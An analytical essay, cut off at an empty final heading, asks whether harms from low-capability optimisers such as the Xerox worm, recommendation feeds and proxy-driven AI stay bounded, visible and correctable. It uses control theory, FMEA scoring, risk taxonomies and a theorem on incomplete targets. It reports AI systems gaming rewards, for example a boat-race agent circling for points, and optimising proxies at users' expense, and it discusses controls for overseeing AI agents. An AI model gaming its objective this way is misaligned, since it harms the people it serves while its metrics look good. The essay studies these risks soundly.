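# Are the harms of weak optimisers bounded, visible and correctable?

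## What the claim about weak optimisers says

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), an optimiser is a process that moves some part of the world towards a small set of outcomes from many starting points, and returns to that course when something disturbs it. Natural selection, markets and programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next are all optimisers, though none of them thinks. Much of the writing on the dangers of AI concerns optimisers that do think, or might one day, and that could model the people overseeing them and plan around those people. People often say that a process without much intelligence cannot do lasting harm, because the damage will stay limited and someone will notice it and put it right.

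An incident at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, a laboratory in California, is a very good case for the reassurance. The centre had over 100 Alto computers on a local network, and many of them stood idle at night. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, described a kind of program that used the idle machines (they had circulated a first account, *Notes on the "Worm" programs*, in 1980). A worm consisted of segments running on separate machines, and each segment stored the number of segments the worm should have. The segments regularly sent one another status messages. When one stopped sending them, the others treated it as lost, found an idle machine and copied the program to it, so the worm kept its size when individual machines dropped out.

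One night the two researchers left a small worm running to exercise this mechanism, and they came back in the morning to dozens of crashed machines. When anyone restarted one, it briefly ran its usual memory test before the worm took it over and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy of the program had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that each new segment failed on starting and the worm, still short of segments, went on to the next machine. They could not tell which machines held a running segment, and some machines were in locked rooms. They had built in an emergency stop, a message that halted every running worm. They sent it and all worm activity stopped, leaving about 100 crashed machines around the building. The users' disks were safe because the worm programs contained no disk driver and so could not write to a disk.

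The harm was limited, people saw it within hours, and they could end it. The worm's lack of intelligence explains little of this. The disks survived because the designers had left out the disk driver. They were also able to stop the worm because they had an "ill-formed but very real concern", in their words, about a runaway program and had prepared for one.

### What makes a process an optimiser

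The definition of an optimiser above follows *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), which uses the term "optimizing system". Such a system tends to evolve towards one of a small set of configurations (the target set) from any starting point in a larger set (the basin of attraction), even if something perturbs it along the way.

His leading example is a short program that computes the square root of two by searching for the value of x that minimises (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the square root of two. The program starts with a guess of 1, calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), at that point, and subtracts one thousandth of the slope from the guess. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. The program repeats this step until the slope is almost zero. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the guess with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next guess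 is 2.916, and the program works its way back to the same answer. Most software does not recover like this. Overwriting a variable in a web server while it is handling a request would probably cause a crash or a wrong page.

Flint says the basin of attraction here is every number the computer can represent, which slightly overstates it. If the intruder writes in 0, where the slope is also zero, the program stops at once with the wrong answer. If the intruder writes in 100, each step overshoots by more than the last until the numbers overflow. These exceptions fit his wider point that every basin has an edge, and that a system beyond the edge no longer moves toward its old target.

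By this definition, every optimiser therefore undoes some interference, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to produce this behaviour. It doesn't require intention, though it can look cunning when people are the ones interfering. Flint's examples include a ball in a valley, which rolls to the bottom from wherever one puts it, and a tree, which sprouts a new trunk after someone cuts it at the base. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimiser, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because a nudge puts it in a new orbit and nothing brings it back. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't qualify because it has no tendency to return a spilt drop.

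Optimisers differ in degree, and Flint measures them in several ways. Robustness is the number of dimensions along which a system can be disturbed, and how far, before it loses its tendency. A barrier across the valley will stop a ball that is rolling by itself, but a capable robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Altering a few memory cells will make a robot put a vase somewhere else, but no such change will send a ball to another valley, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells at once. Flint also asks whether a system divides into a part that optimises and a part on which it acts. A robot with a vase divides in this way, and small damage to the robot is enough to stop it, but a tree has no separate optimising part. These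 properties affect how hard a harmful process is to correct, but they don't track intelligence very closely, since a tree can survive injuries that would stop a robot.

A reviewer writing beneath the essay objected that the definition is too broad. If bacteria optimise for infection, and a warming climate for higher temperatures, then "optimisation risk" covers pandemics and climate change along with AI, and these call for very different remedies. The reviewer would have started from agents, which also learn and can therefore steer towards an outcome in unfamiliar surroundings. The objection is serious for a theory of advanced AI, but it is weaker against a claim about processes that are not agents, because requiring learning across many environments would exclude most of the cases the claim concerns.

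### Which processes count

Natural selection is the oldest example. Variants that leave more descendants become more common, and if a farmer kills most of the pests in a field, the survivors' descendants again evolve towards whatever reproduces best there. The substrate of such a process is whatever it feeds on or acts upon, such as hosts for a parasite, crops for a pest or customers for a firm.

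Markets work similarly. Sellers who earn more expand and others copy them, so when one firm closes, a rival often takes over its customers with much the same product. A numerical target can have this effect inside an organisation. The target is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that the process optimises instead of what people want, such as arrests instead of public safety. If a manager who distorted the work to meet the target is replaced, the successor is under the same pressure to meet it.

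Trained scoring systems are programs that learn from past records to give each case a number, such as the chance that a patient has sepsis or that a user will watch a video. Flint does not count a fixed network that identifies faces as an optimising system, and by the same reasoning a fixed scoring formula isn't one either. The optimiser is the training process, or the whole loop in which a company collects results, retrains the system and puts it back into use.

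*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, discusses a tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis. The tool appeared accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs in training was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which physicians do to treat sepsis. Training had made the tool accurate on old records in a way that was useless in practice. But the finished tool was no longer optimising, so it had no tendency to restore its errors if someone removed them. A video feed that retrains every day on what people watched the day before keeps optimising, so it could restore them.

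An ordinary software bug is not an optimiser, however much harm it does. A payroll program with a rounding error may underpay thousands of people for years, but a payslip that a clerk corrects stays correct, and nothing restores the error once a programmer fixes the faulty line. The Xerox incident involved both a bug and an optimiser. The corrupted copy alone would have crashed one machine, but the mechanism for replacing lost segments spread the fault to about a hundred.

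### Low capability, speed and scale

The claim is reassuring partly because the word "weak" is ambiguous. Here it means that the process has low capability, with no model of the people overseeing it and no ability to plan around them. A process can be weak in this sense and still run fast, affect much of the world or exist in many copies.

A program does not need understanding to spread quickly. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* describes a self-replicating program that someone released on the Internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. Within hours it had spread to hundreds or thousands of computers across the United States and overloaded many of them so heavily that they were unusable. It did this even though it could not reason about the administrators who were working to remove it.

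Copies can also multiply without any plan. Shoch and Hupp considered a worm with two segments at opposite ends of a network cable. If someone unplugs the device that relays signals between them, each segment stops receiving signals from the other, treats it as failed and starts a replacement. When the relay comes back, there are two worms of two segments each, so the number of segments has doubled even though every segment followed its rule correctly.

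### The claim and its terms

Set out in full, the claim runs as follows.

1. Some optimisers have low capability: they have no model of their overseers and cannot plan around them.
2. Because of this, the damage they do is bounded.
3. Because of this, the damage is visible.
4. Because of this, the damage is correctable.
5. An optimiser with low capability therefore cannot do serious harm that lasts.

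The claim is that the harms of weak optimisers are bounded, visible and correctable because the optimisers are weak. A process's harms may have any of these properties for reasons unrelated to its capability, as with the Xerox worm. The reassurance then depends on the designers or the surroundings, and is lost when they change. The three properties also need precise definitions, because the everyday meaning of each leaves out something important.

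**Bounded.** Damage is bounded when it stops at a stated ceiling, short of using up everything the process can act on. Without the last condition, every forest fire would count as bounded, because it goes out once the forest is gone. The ceiling also needs a unit. The worm at Xerox did no damage measured in files on disks, but measured in working computers it came close to the maximum, disabling about 100 machines out of a stock not much larger. One also has to ask what keeps the damage below the ceiling. Flint notes that a tree stops growing because of the physics of moving sugars up and down a trunk, while a person bent on making money has a target with no upper limit.

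Damage is **visible** when someone able to act notices it and traces it to the process within a stated time. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, because the person who suffers a harm often can't stop it, and someone who sees the harm clearly may blame the wrong thing. At Xerox, Shoch and Hupp had written the program, found the crashed machines and could stop it, so they traced the damage to it immediately. They also worked to make damage visible by writing a monitoring program, the "worm watcher", which logged the state of each segment and could shut down a worm that grew past set limits.

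Damage is **correctable** when people can stop the process and restore the earlier state with an amount of effort or money that someone is willing to spend. Stopping and restoring are separate tasks. The emergency message stopped the worm everywhere at once, but no one could restart a crashed Alto over the network, so somebody had to walk up to each machine. This was a morning's inconvenience, and nobody had a reason to refuse it.

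In other cases, it is harder to settle who bears the burden. Some people may get income, habits or position from a harmful process and defend it for that reason; these people are its constituency. A process can also become harder to remove over time, including politically, which is called entrenchment. How much there is to restore depends in part on the response delay, which is the time people take to notice a harm after it starts plus the time they then take to respond effectively.

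### Who holds which part

Richard Ngo defended parts of this claim in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, which considers systems that are not autonomous agents with general abilities. He began from two default expectations about new technology. The first is that technologies are often very useful, with benefits that significantly outweigh their harms. His example was search engines, which companies tune to easily measured quantities but which still give people far better access to information than before. The second is that people will stop uses of a technology that are bad for humanity. Ngo called this expectation less reliable, since plenty of harmful uses continue, but added that an unprecedented harm ought to attract unprecedented support for preventing it.

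The expectation about benefits does not bear on whether harms are bounded, visible or correctable, because a technology can do more good than harm even when the harm is large, hidden and permanent. The expectation that people will stop harmful uses is a version of premise 4, but it covers only stopping, not restoring. It also assumes premise 3, because support for stopping a harm will be in proportion to its size only if people can see how large it is.

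Ngo no longer fully endorses the section in which these expectations appear. He wrote it in response to a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which society slowly loses control of its direction to systems that pursue easily measured goals. Ngo had taken the scenario to be about narrow systems that are not agents, but Christiano replied that he had not meant to restrict it in that way. This correction leaves open whether the expectations are good guides to technology in general. Elsewhere in the post, Ngo comes nearer to premise 2. He thought it plausible that AI-driven addiction would become a large public health problem but not a catastrophe, because knowledge of the danger would spread and people would find tools to protect themselves. This would limit the harm, though at a high level, and the limit would depend on the public's response.

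Narayanan and Kapoor make a fuller case, which covers AI in general, including systems far more advanced than those of 2025. On accidents, they argue that developers and deployers should carry the main responsibility, that market forces will in many cases give them enough reason to do so, and that regulation should fill any gaps. They think poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the field in safety. Cruise deployed more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that poor safety records helped to cause these commercial failures. But the sample is small, and some of the pressure they attribute to the market came from the authorities' power to revoke a licence. Regulation also mattered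 in the essay's historical cases of meatpacking, mining and steamboats, where competition drove safety down until regulation made companies bear the costs.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the claim about weak optimisers when they discuss a well-known game-playing agent. Its designers rewarded it for points in a boat race, and it learned to circle one spot, hitting the same targets without ever finishing. They expect that agents designed this way will prove "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real settings. They argue that a system that takes its instructions too literally would fail early, where little is at stake, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This argument depends on the failure being visible to the people running the system, as it is when a boat goes in circles. It is weaker when the system scores well on the measure its owners watch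 and the damage falls on somebody else.

For harms that get through, they recommend resilience, by which they mean acting in advance so that society can limit the damage. They discuss measures such as circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it passes a safety threshold, and designs that make a system's actions reversible. Stock exchanges adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated high-speed trading probably played a part. Such measures would make harms more bounded and more correctable, so recommending them implies that harms are not bounded and correctable without help.

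Narayanan and Kapoor name conditions under which their optimism might fail. Competition could be fierce enough to override the usual incentives, or a single company could grow so large that its mistakes would be catastrophic before it went bankrupt and others could learn from its failure. They also give an example where the usual safeguards have arguably already fallen short. Social media recommendation algorithms are a kind of AI that critics blame for many social ills, and the companies have arguably given safety too little weight. Pressure from TikTok pushed competitors to rely on recommendations even more. Market forces did not align revenue with social benefit, and regulators were slow to act.

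They explain the contrast with transport partly by history, since car makers and governments have had more than a century to develop safety standards, and partly by how easily harm can be attributed. When a car crashes, investigators can usually connect the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. With social media, that connection is extremely hard to establish, and the research remains inconclusive and contested. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Social media is an awkward exception to the claim about weak optimisers, because a recommendation feed that retrains on its users' behaviour is a central example of a weak optimiser.

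Neither Ngo nor Narayanan and Kapoor claim that every weak optimiser is bounded, visible and correctable. Ngo holds, with qualifications, that people will stop what harms them. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that institutions can contain most accidents if people maintain and strengthen those institutions. Their restatement of this position, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that the social effects of powerful technologies are hard to predict, so resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as for catastrophes. It also states that many limits on the power of AI systems are, and should be, external to the systems. If that is right, a harmful process stays within limits because of what surrounds it, and its low capability contributes little or nothing.

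## Why no one of the three properties implies another

Premises 2, 3 and 4 of the claim are separate, though they are easy to mistake for a single reassurance. A harm can stay small without being correctable, and people may be able to correct a harm they have not seen. A model with one equation shows why.

### A model with three numbers

Let h be the amount of harm at a given moment, such as the number of machines out of action, and let u be the effort people put into responding. The harm changes at the rate

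dh/dt = a·h + b·u

and the people watching it see a reading, y = c·h.

The number a is the harm's growth rate when nobody responds, so the harm after t days is its starting level multiplied by e^(at). With a = 0.1 per day it doubles about every seven days, and with a = −0.1 it halves about every seven days. The number b is the effect of one unit of effort, and it is negative when effort reduces the harm. The number c is how strongly the reading reflects the harm. If c is zero, the reading stays at zero however large the harm becomes.

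The harm is bounded if a is negative, visible if c is not zero, and correctable if b is not zero. When a is negative, the harm never rises above its starting level, and its total over time is at most the starting level divided by the size of a. For example, if 100 machines are broken at the start and a = −0.1, the total loss is at most 1,000 machine-days.

These conditions require less than the full definitions. But we can add to the story an alert observer and someone willing to pay, and remove any outside limit on the harm, without changing a, b or c. One consistent counterexample is enough to refute an implication.

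The equation does not constrain the three numbers relative to one another. Leaving aside the borderline case a = 0, where the harm neither grows nor fades by itself, there are eight combinations.

| Bounded (a < 0) | Visible (c ≠ 0) | Correctable (b ≠ 0) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The harm fades, and people who see it can make it fade faster. |
| yes | yes | no | People watch the harm fade and cannot hurry it. |
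| yes | no | yes | The harm fades unseen; a response would work, but no reading calls for one. |
| yes | no | no | The harm fades unseen and out of reach. |
| no | yes | yes | The harm grows until people respond to what they see. |
| no | yes | no | People watch the harm grow and cannot stop it. |
| no | no | yes | The harm grows unseen, although a response would work. |
| no | no | no | The harm grows unseen and out of reach. |

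Every row is possible, so even two of the properties together do not guarantee the third. The algebra cannot show whether real weak optimisers fill all eight rows, because that is a historical question.

In control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, these conditions are called stability, observability and controllability. A system is stable if it returns to rest when left alone, observable if someone can work out its internal state from its readings over a period, and controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. For a system with one internal number, these conditions are a < 0, c ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0. For larger systems, engineers replace the three numbers with matrices, and the tests for observability and controllability also depend on the system's internal dynamics. A harm that nobody can measure directly may therefore show up through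 its effect on something that people do measure. The three properties remain independent, because the one-number systems in the table are special cases of the larger ones.

Larger systems can also fail in a way that one number cannot represent. Suppose a harm has two unconnected parts, the monitoring covers one of them, and the only remedy works on the other. The people in charge could truthfully report that they have a working monitor and a working remedy, but they could never tell from the readings when the remedy is needed.

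### What a response needs

Although the three numbers are independent, a response guided by readings needs two of them at once. Suppose people set their effort in proportion to the reading, so that u = k·y, where k is how strongly they react. Substituting c·h for y gives

dh/dt = (a + b·k·c)·h

and the harm fades if the bracket is negative. With a = 0.1, b = −1 and c = 0.5, any k above 0.2 turns growth into decline. If c is only 0.005, k has to exceed 20, and a response that strong also magnifies every error in the reading a hundred times more than before. If either b or c is zero, the middle term disappears and the harm grows at its own rate whatever k is. (The calculation treats the response as immediate; delay makes the condition harder to meet.)

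A harm that nobody can see may still end by luck, as when an office replaces its infected computers because they are old. Otherwise, ending it takes a blanket precaution, which is applied all the time without measuring the harm. Suppose the harm grows at a rate of 0.1 per day and a constant precaution removes 5 units a day. Growth and removal are then equal at 50 units. A harm that starts at 40 is gone in about 16 days, but one that starts at 60 keeps growing, and nobody has a measurement to show that the precaution is too weak. Somebody also has to keep up the precaution without knowing whether there is any harm to remove, or when it would be safe to stop. Some precautions take much less effort. Leaving the disk driver out of the Xerox worm, for example, took almost no effort and gave protection that did not depend on anyone noticing a problem.

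The feedback formula also means that years of limited damage may be evidence about b and c but little evidence about a. A harm with a positive a will stay small for as long as people watch it and respond, and from outside it looks the same as a harm that is inherently bounded. The difference appears only when the monitoring lapses or the remedy stops working, and the harm starts growing at its own rate again.

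Size and visibility are also linked in practice, but in a way that weakens the reassurance, since a harm can go unnoticed because it is bounded. People seldom react to a reading until it passes some threshold. If the threshold is 10 and c is 0.5, nobody reacts until the harm reaches 20. A growing harm will eventually reach that level, but one that starts at 15 and fades will never prompt a reaction.

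### Three ratings multiplied into one

Because the properties are independent, a single score that combines them must lose information. Car manufacturers have long experience of this from using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and decides which to deal with first. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, writes that the method dates from 1949 and reached the car industry through Ford in the 1970s.

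The team gives each failure three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection is how likely existing checks are to miss the failure, from 1 if they will almost certainly catch it to 10 if they almost certainly won't. Engineers traditionally multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, then worked through the failures starting with the highest number.

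Barsalou compares two failures rated for severity, occurrence and detection. The first, rated 10, 6 and 2, could threaten someone's life but has an excellent check in place. Customers would barely notice the second, rated 2, 6 and 10, but almost nothing would catch it. Multiplying the three ratings gives 120 for both failures, as it does for 22 other combinations.

Engineers had worked around the problem for years before they replaced the formula. Quality Digest (2020) describes an older rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, whatever its score. The FMEA manual from North America's Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2008) already suggested that engineers should not rely mainly on the score to assess risk. In June 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook, and AIAG (2019) announced that a method called Action Priority would replace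 the score.

Gray (2019), the group's director of quality products, explained the change in a slide presentation, *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*. Multiplying the three factors gives them equal weight, so it cannot distinguish between combinations with the same score; his example was a score of 80, which 21 combinations produce. Action Priority instead uses a table that assigns High, Medium or Low to each of the 1,000 possible combinations, giving most weight to severity, then to occurrence and least to detection. It rates the life-threatening failure in Barsalou's pair High and the trivial one Low. The team must act on a High rating or write down a strong justification for not acting, but it does not have to act on a Low one.

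Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings to see whether the new method would mean less work. A company that used to act on every score of 100 or more, and now acted on every High and Medium, would take the same number of actions. On that comparison, the new table mainly changes which failures get attention. Ratings in a real factory may be distributed differently from the simulated ones.

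Action Priority corrects the weighting, but it still combines three ratings into one, and neither method rates whether anyone could undo the failure. Irreversible damage can affect the result only if the team reflects it in the severity rating. This omission is tolerable in a car factory, where the aim is to stop failures before production begins and, according to Gray's slides, the actions either make a failure less likely or make it easier to detect. The omission is serious, however, when the question is whether a harm is correctable.

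The detection rating in the old formula let a good check lower the score of even the most severe failure. That is reasonable when an inspector can pull a faulty part off the line before anyone drives the car. When a check reveals harm after it has happened, a lower score is reasonable only if someone can still repair the damage.

### Lists that keep the properties apart

Other ways of assessing risk avoid a single score. *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999) proposes eight criteria for judging risks from nature and technology. Damage potential, probability and remaining uncertainty are familiar from ordinary risk analysis. The other five are ubiquity (how widely the damage spreads geographically), persistency (how long it lasts), irreversibility (whether people can restore the earlier situation), delay effect (the time between the initial event and the damage) and the potential to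 provoke social conflict. *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (Klinke and Renn, 2002) also presents this approach, and distinguishes strategies based on risk, precaution and public discussion.

Damage potential and ubiquity mainly concern whether a harm is bounded. Irreversibility concerns whether it is correctable. This is separate from persistency because a long-lasting harm may still have a remedy, such as replanting forests or cleaning water. No criterion covers visibility directly, although a long delay is one reason people fail to connect a harm with its cause.

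Klinke and Renn also provide the best objection to relying too heavily on the table of eight combinations. They observe that some of their criteria are closely linked in practice, and that other combinations are possible in theory but have few or no real examples. If the same were true of bounded, visible and correctable, the reassurance might hold as a rule of thumb even though it does not hold logically. The eight rows show only that the rule would need evidence for each kind of process.

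Despite the coupling, they sorted risks into six classes according to which criteria reach an extreme, rather than placing them on a single scale. They named the classes after figures from Greek myth and matched them to different kinds of management. Pandora's box covers damage that is widespread, persistent and irreversible, for which they recommend precaution. Cassandra covers damage that arrives so long after its cause that people ignore the warnings, and for this they recommend public discussion. A single score could rank these two classes equally and would not show that they need different treatment.

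European law on AI also separates the size of a harm from its reversibility. Under Article 7 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must weigh a set of criteria before adding new uses of AI to the list of high-risk systems. One is the potential extent of the harm, including its intensity and its ability to affect many people. Another is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, and the Act does not count outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Whether a human can override the system is a separate criterion, so the Act also distinguishes stopping a process from undoing its results.

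Article 7 is less thorough about visibility. The Commission must consider whether a use has already caused harm, as shown for example by reports to national authorities, but nobody will report a harm that nobody has noticed. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is for companies that build the most widely used models, also treats reach, speed and difficulty of reversal as separate characteristics of a systemic risk. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists more than 66 types of harm and treats reversibility and duration as attributes that any of them may have.

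### Why review cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible

Listing the properties separately doesn't settle whether more of one can make up for too little of another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, August 2026), a preliminary paper, answers this question mathematically for one important case. It studies AI systems that take actions, such as sending payments, instead of only making predictions. Nagaraj and Lee both work within the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity.

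They consider three controls. Review means people check the system's actions and block harmful ones. Reversibility means people can undo an action or limit how far its effects reach. Prevention makes a whole class of actions impossible, for instance by never giving the system permission to perform them. In terms of the three properties, review depends on visibility and on the ability to stop an action. Reversibility provides the other part of correction, which is restoring what the action changed, and prevention bounds the harm in advance.

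The theorem concerns the average loss in the worst cases, which financial regulators call expected shortfall. At a level of 99%, it is the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes. Nagaraj and Lee divide the loss in each episode into a recoverable part and an irreversible part. Review and reversibility can shrink the recoverable part as close to zero as anyone is willing to pay for, but they leave the irreversible part untouched. If each irreversible event costs at least θ and happens with probability p, then without prevention the expected shortfall at level τ cannot fall below

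θ × min{1, p/(1 − τ)}

however much review and reversibility an organisation buys. If this floor is above the loss the organisation is prepared to accept, it has to use prevention.

In Nagaraj and Lee's worked example, irreversible transfers of at least $50,000 occur in about 0.59% of episodes, so they can make up 59% of the worst 1%. This puts the floor at roughly $30,000, well above the acceptable loss of $2,500. In simulation the floor was higher, at about $148,000, because most of the transfers were well above the minimum. The cheapest combination of controls that met every limit ruled out about 99% of the irreversible transfers, even though a unit of prevention cost four times as much as a unit of review. Nagaraj and Lee warn against reading these illustrative figures as estimates of any real system.

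The result assumes that losses from different actions add up in a simple way, that review and reversibility reduce recoverable losses by a fixed proportion for each unit spent, and that expected shortfall, taken over a finite list of possible attack conditions, is the right measure. The fourth and most important assumption is that only prevention can affect the irreversible class. The theorem is close to a restatement of that assumption, and its practical use is the formula, which an engineer can apply before building anything.

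Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the assumption may fail. If reviewers have probability q of stopping an irreversible action before it takes effect, the floor is multiplied by 1 − q, and review can partly substitute for prevention. On their figures, reviewers would have to stop more than 98% of such actions to lower the floor from $148,000 to $2,500.

The line between prevention and review is also partly a matter of definition. The paper counts it as prevention when every irreversible action has to go through a separate channel with its own authorisation, but if a person approves payments in that channel, most offices would call this review. The label matters less than whether the check comes before the act and covers every instance.

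An earlier simulation in the same paper, which does not use the disputed assumption, is in some ways more persuasive. Its reviewers block nine out of ten harmful actions they examine, but their capacity is limited, so they examine a smaller share when many actions need attention at once. Review does reduce irreversible events, to about 6.6 in every 10,000 episodes. That is within the simulation's limit of one in 1,000, which looks strict for a single episode, but at a million episodes a year it still means about 660 irreversible events.

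## What sets the limit on the damage

Even a harm that nobody sees and nobody can stop will end once it has nothing left to act on, and most end sooner. According to premise 2 of the claim, they end sooner because the process has low capability. To check this for a particular limit, one can imagine moving the process, unchanged, into different surroundings. If the limit still holds there, it comes from the optimiser; otherwise it came from the original surroundings and may not be present in others.

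The Xerox worm had limits of both sorts. It had no disk driver, so users' disks would have been safe on any network. But the program did not limit the number of crashed machines to about 100. That number reflected the size of the building's network, and the worm could have crashed more on a network of 10,000 similar computers.

### Exhaustion, reach, damping and coupling

The crudest limit on the damage is that a process runs out of whatever it feeds on. This does not count as a bound, though some processes stop before they have used everything up. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, people mix evenly and become immune when they recover. If each early case infects two other people, the disease dies out after infecting about 80% of the population. The remaining 20% escape because most of the people a patient meets by then are already immune. Births or fading immunity can start the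 epidemic again, so this limit depends on the supply of new hosts as well as on the disease.

Reach is the number of decisions a process makes, or the number of bodies it enters. Suppose a hospital's scoring program wrongly turns away 2% of 5,000 patients a year, which is 100 people. If 500 hospitals of the same size install it, it wrongly turns away 50,000 a year, though the program is no more capable than before. A clerk applying the same rule could harm only the patients whose files that clerk handled. Reach therefore depends on who installs the program, or on how many machines will accept a copy. Simplicity can also increase reach, because small programs are easy to copy. The Slammer worm of 2003, for example, fitted into a single packet of data.

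Other people can also build in damping, which is anything that slows or halts a process as it grows, such as the circuit breakers on stock exchanges or the emergency message at Xerox. Low capability helps here, because a process that cannot plan will not deliberately disable these safeguards. But the safeguards still depend on the people who maintain them, and selection can weaken them without any planning, as when bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

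Coupling works in the opposite direction, by carrying damage onwards. If each unit of harm causes m further units, and m is below 1, one initial unit leads to a total of

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

The total is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. When m is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the harm continues until something else stops it. A small increase in how tightly things connect can therefore turn a contained harm into an uncontained one, even if the process that started it stays the same.

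### A theorem about incomplete targets

These four influences have little to do with what the process is pursuing. A target that includes part of what people value might also limit the damage by doing them some good, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such a target fails to do so.

In the model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes. People's utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. C also rises with every attribute, so once all the resources are in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The process increases a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, changing the world gradually until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

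Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. A shared budget limits the sum of their squares to at most 100. Suppose the proxy is revenue plus engagement, and the system starts with low values for these two and high values for the others.

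| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Pursuing the proxy raises utility at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four attributes are equal. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls, and people end up worse off than when they started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this as an instance of their theorem, but the loss in it has a limit. Because the budget squares each attribute, pushing one below zero uses resources instead of freeing them, so diversity and well-being stop at zero and utility stops at 14.1. The loss can be unlimited under a budget where negative amounts free resources. Suppose two attributes, x and y, share a budget x + y ≤ 10, and an amount z of either one contributes 1 − 2^(−z) to utility. Each extra unit then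 adds half as much utility as the one before, and each unit lost lowers utility by twice as much as the one before. A negative amount stands for a condition worse than absence, such as a river that has lost its fish and begun to poison wells. If the proxy counts only x, optimising it drives y down, and utility falls from 1.94 at an even split to about 1 when x is 10 and y is 0, about −30 when y is −5 and about −1,022 when y is −10.

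The theorem assumes that, for every level of utility u, the states that are both possible and at least as good as u form a compact set, which here means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then for any u, however low, the process will end with utility at or below u, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy among those at least as good as u. Giving up a little of the omitted attribute there frees resources for something the proxy counts, which raises the proxy. The proxy's maximum must therefore lie among the states that are worse than u.

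The guarantee fails without compactness. If every unit of x and y were always worth 1, moving resources from y to x would leave the total at 10 and do no harm.

Economists described a human version of this problem in 1991, when Holmström and Milgrom showed that people paid by results shift their effort towards measured tasks. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds its analysis of AI on this finding. An employee can see what the measure leaves out, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result doesn't require an optimiser that can. They treat the process as a black box, and the result holds "regardless of the optimization algorithm", so trial and error would produce it as well as reasoning would, as long as the process keeps improving the proxy until no improvement is left.

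### When the conditions fail

Real processes often fall short of that requirement. They run out of money, settle on a result that small changes cannot improve, or lose their support first. Stopping short can be fortunate, because *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that when a learning system pursues a proxy, the true reward commonly rises before it falls. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper derives a safe stopping point, though stopping there can sacrifice some of the true reward. To calculate that point, someone outside the process has to know an upper limit on how far the proxy diverges from the true reward, and they then have to stop the process.

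Many omitted attributes also have a natural floor. A fishery cannot hold fewer than zero fish, so the loss there is finite. But this limit offers little protection, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. In the recommendation example, total utility falls by less than a third from its peak, while diversity and well-being disappear.

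The theorem also assumes that reducing an omitted attribute always frees something that can be used to increase the proxy. Some attributes don't compete with the proxy like this. A farmer paid by the tonne still has a reason to look after the soil, at least over the years when poor soil would reduce the harvest.

Finally, people can change the proxy, or damp the process from outside by slowing it or switching it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who inspects the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the process off. In the worst case, a wasteful process might destroy a large amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off immediately. If the process wastes nothing, the person can do better by choosing for the proxy, at each inspection, the attributes that currently add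 most to utility for the resources they use. Utility then improves, as long as the process moves slowly enough between inspections.

### Later extensions and a challenge

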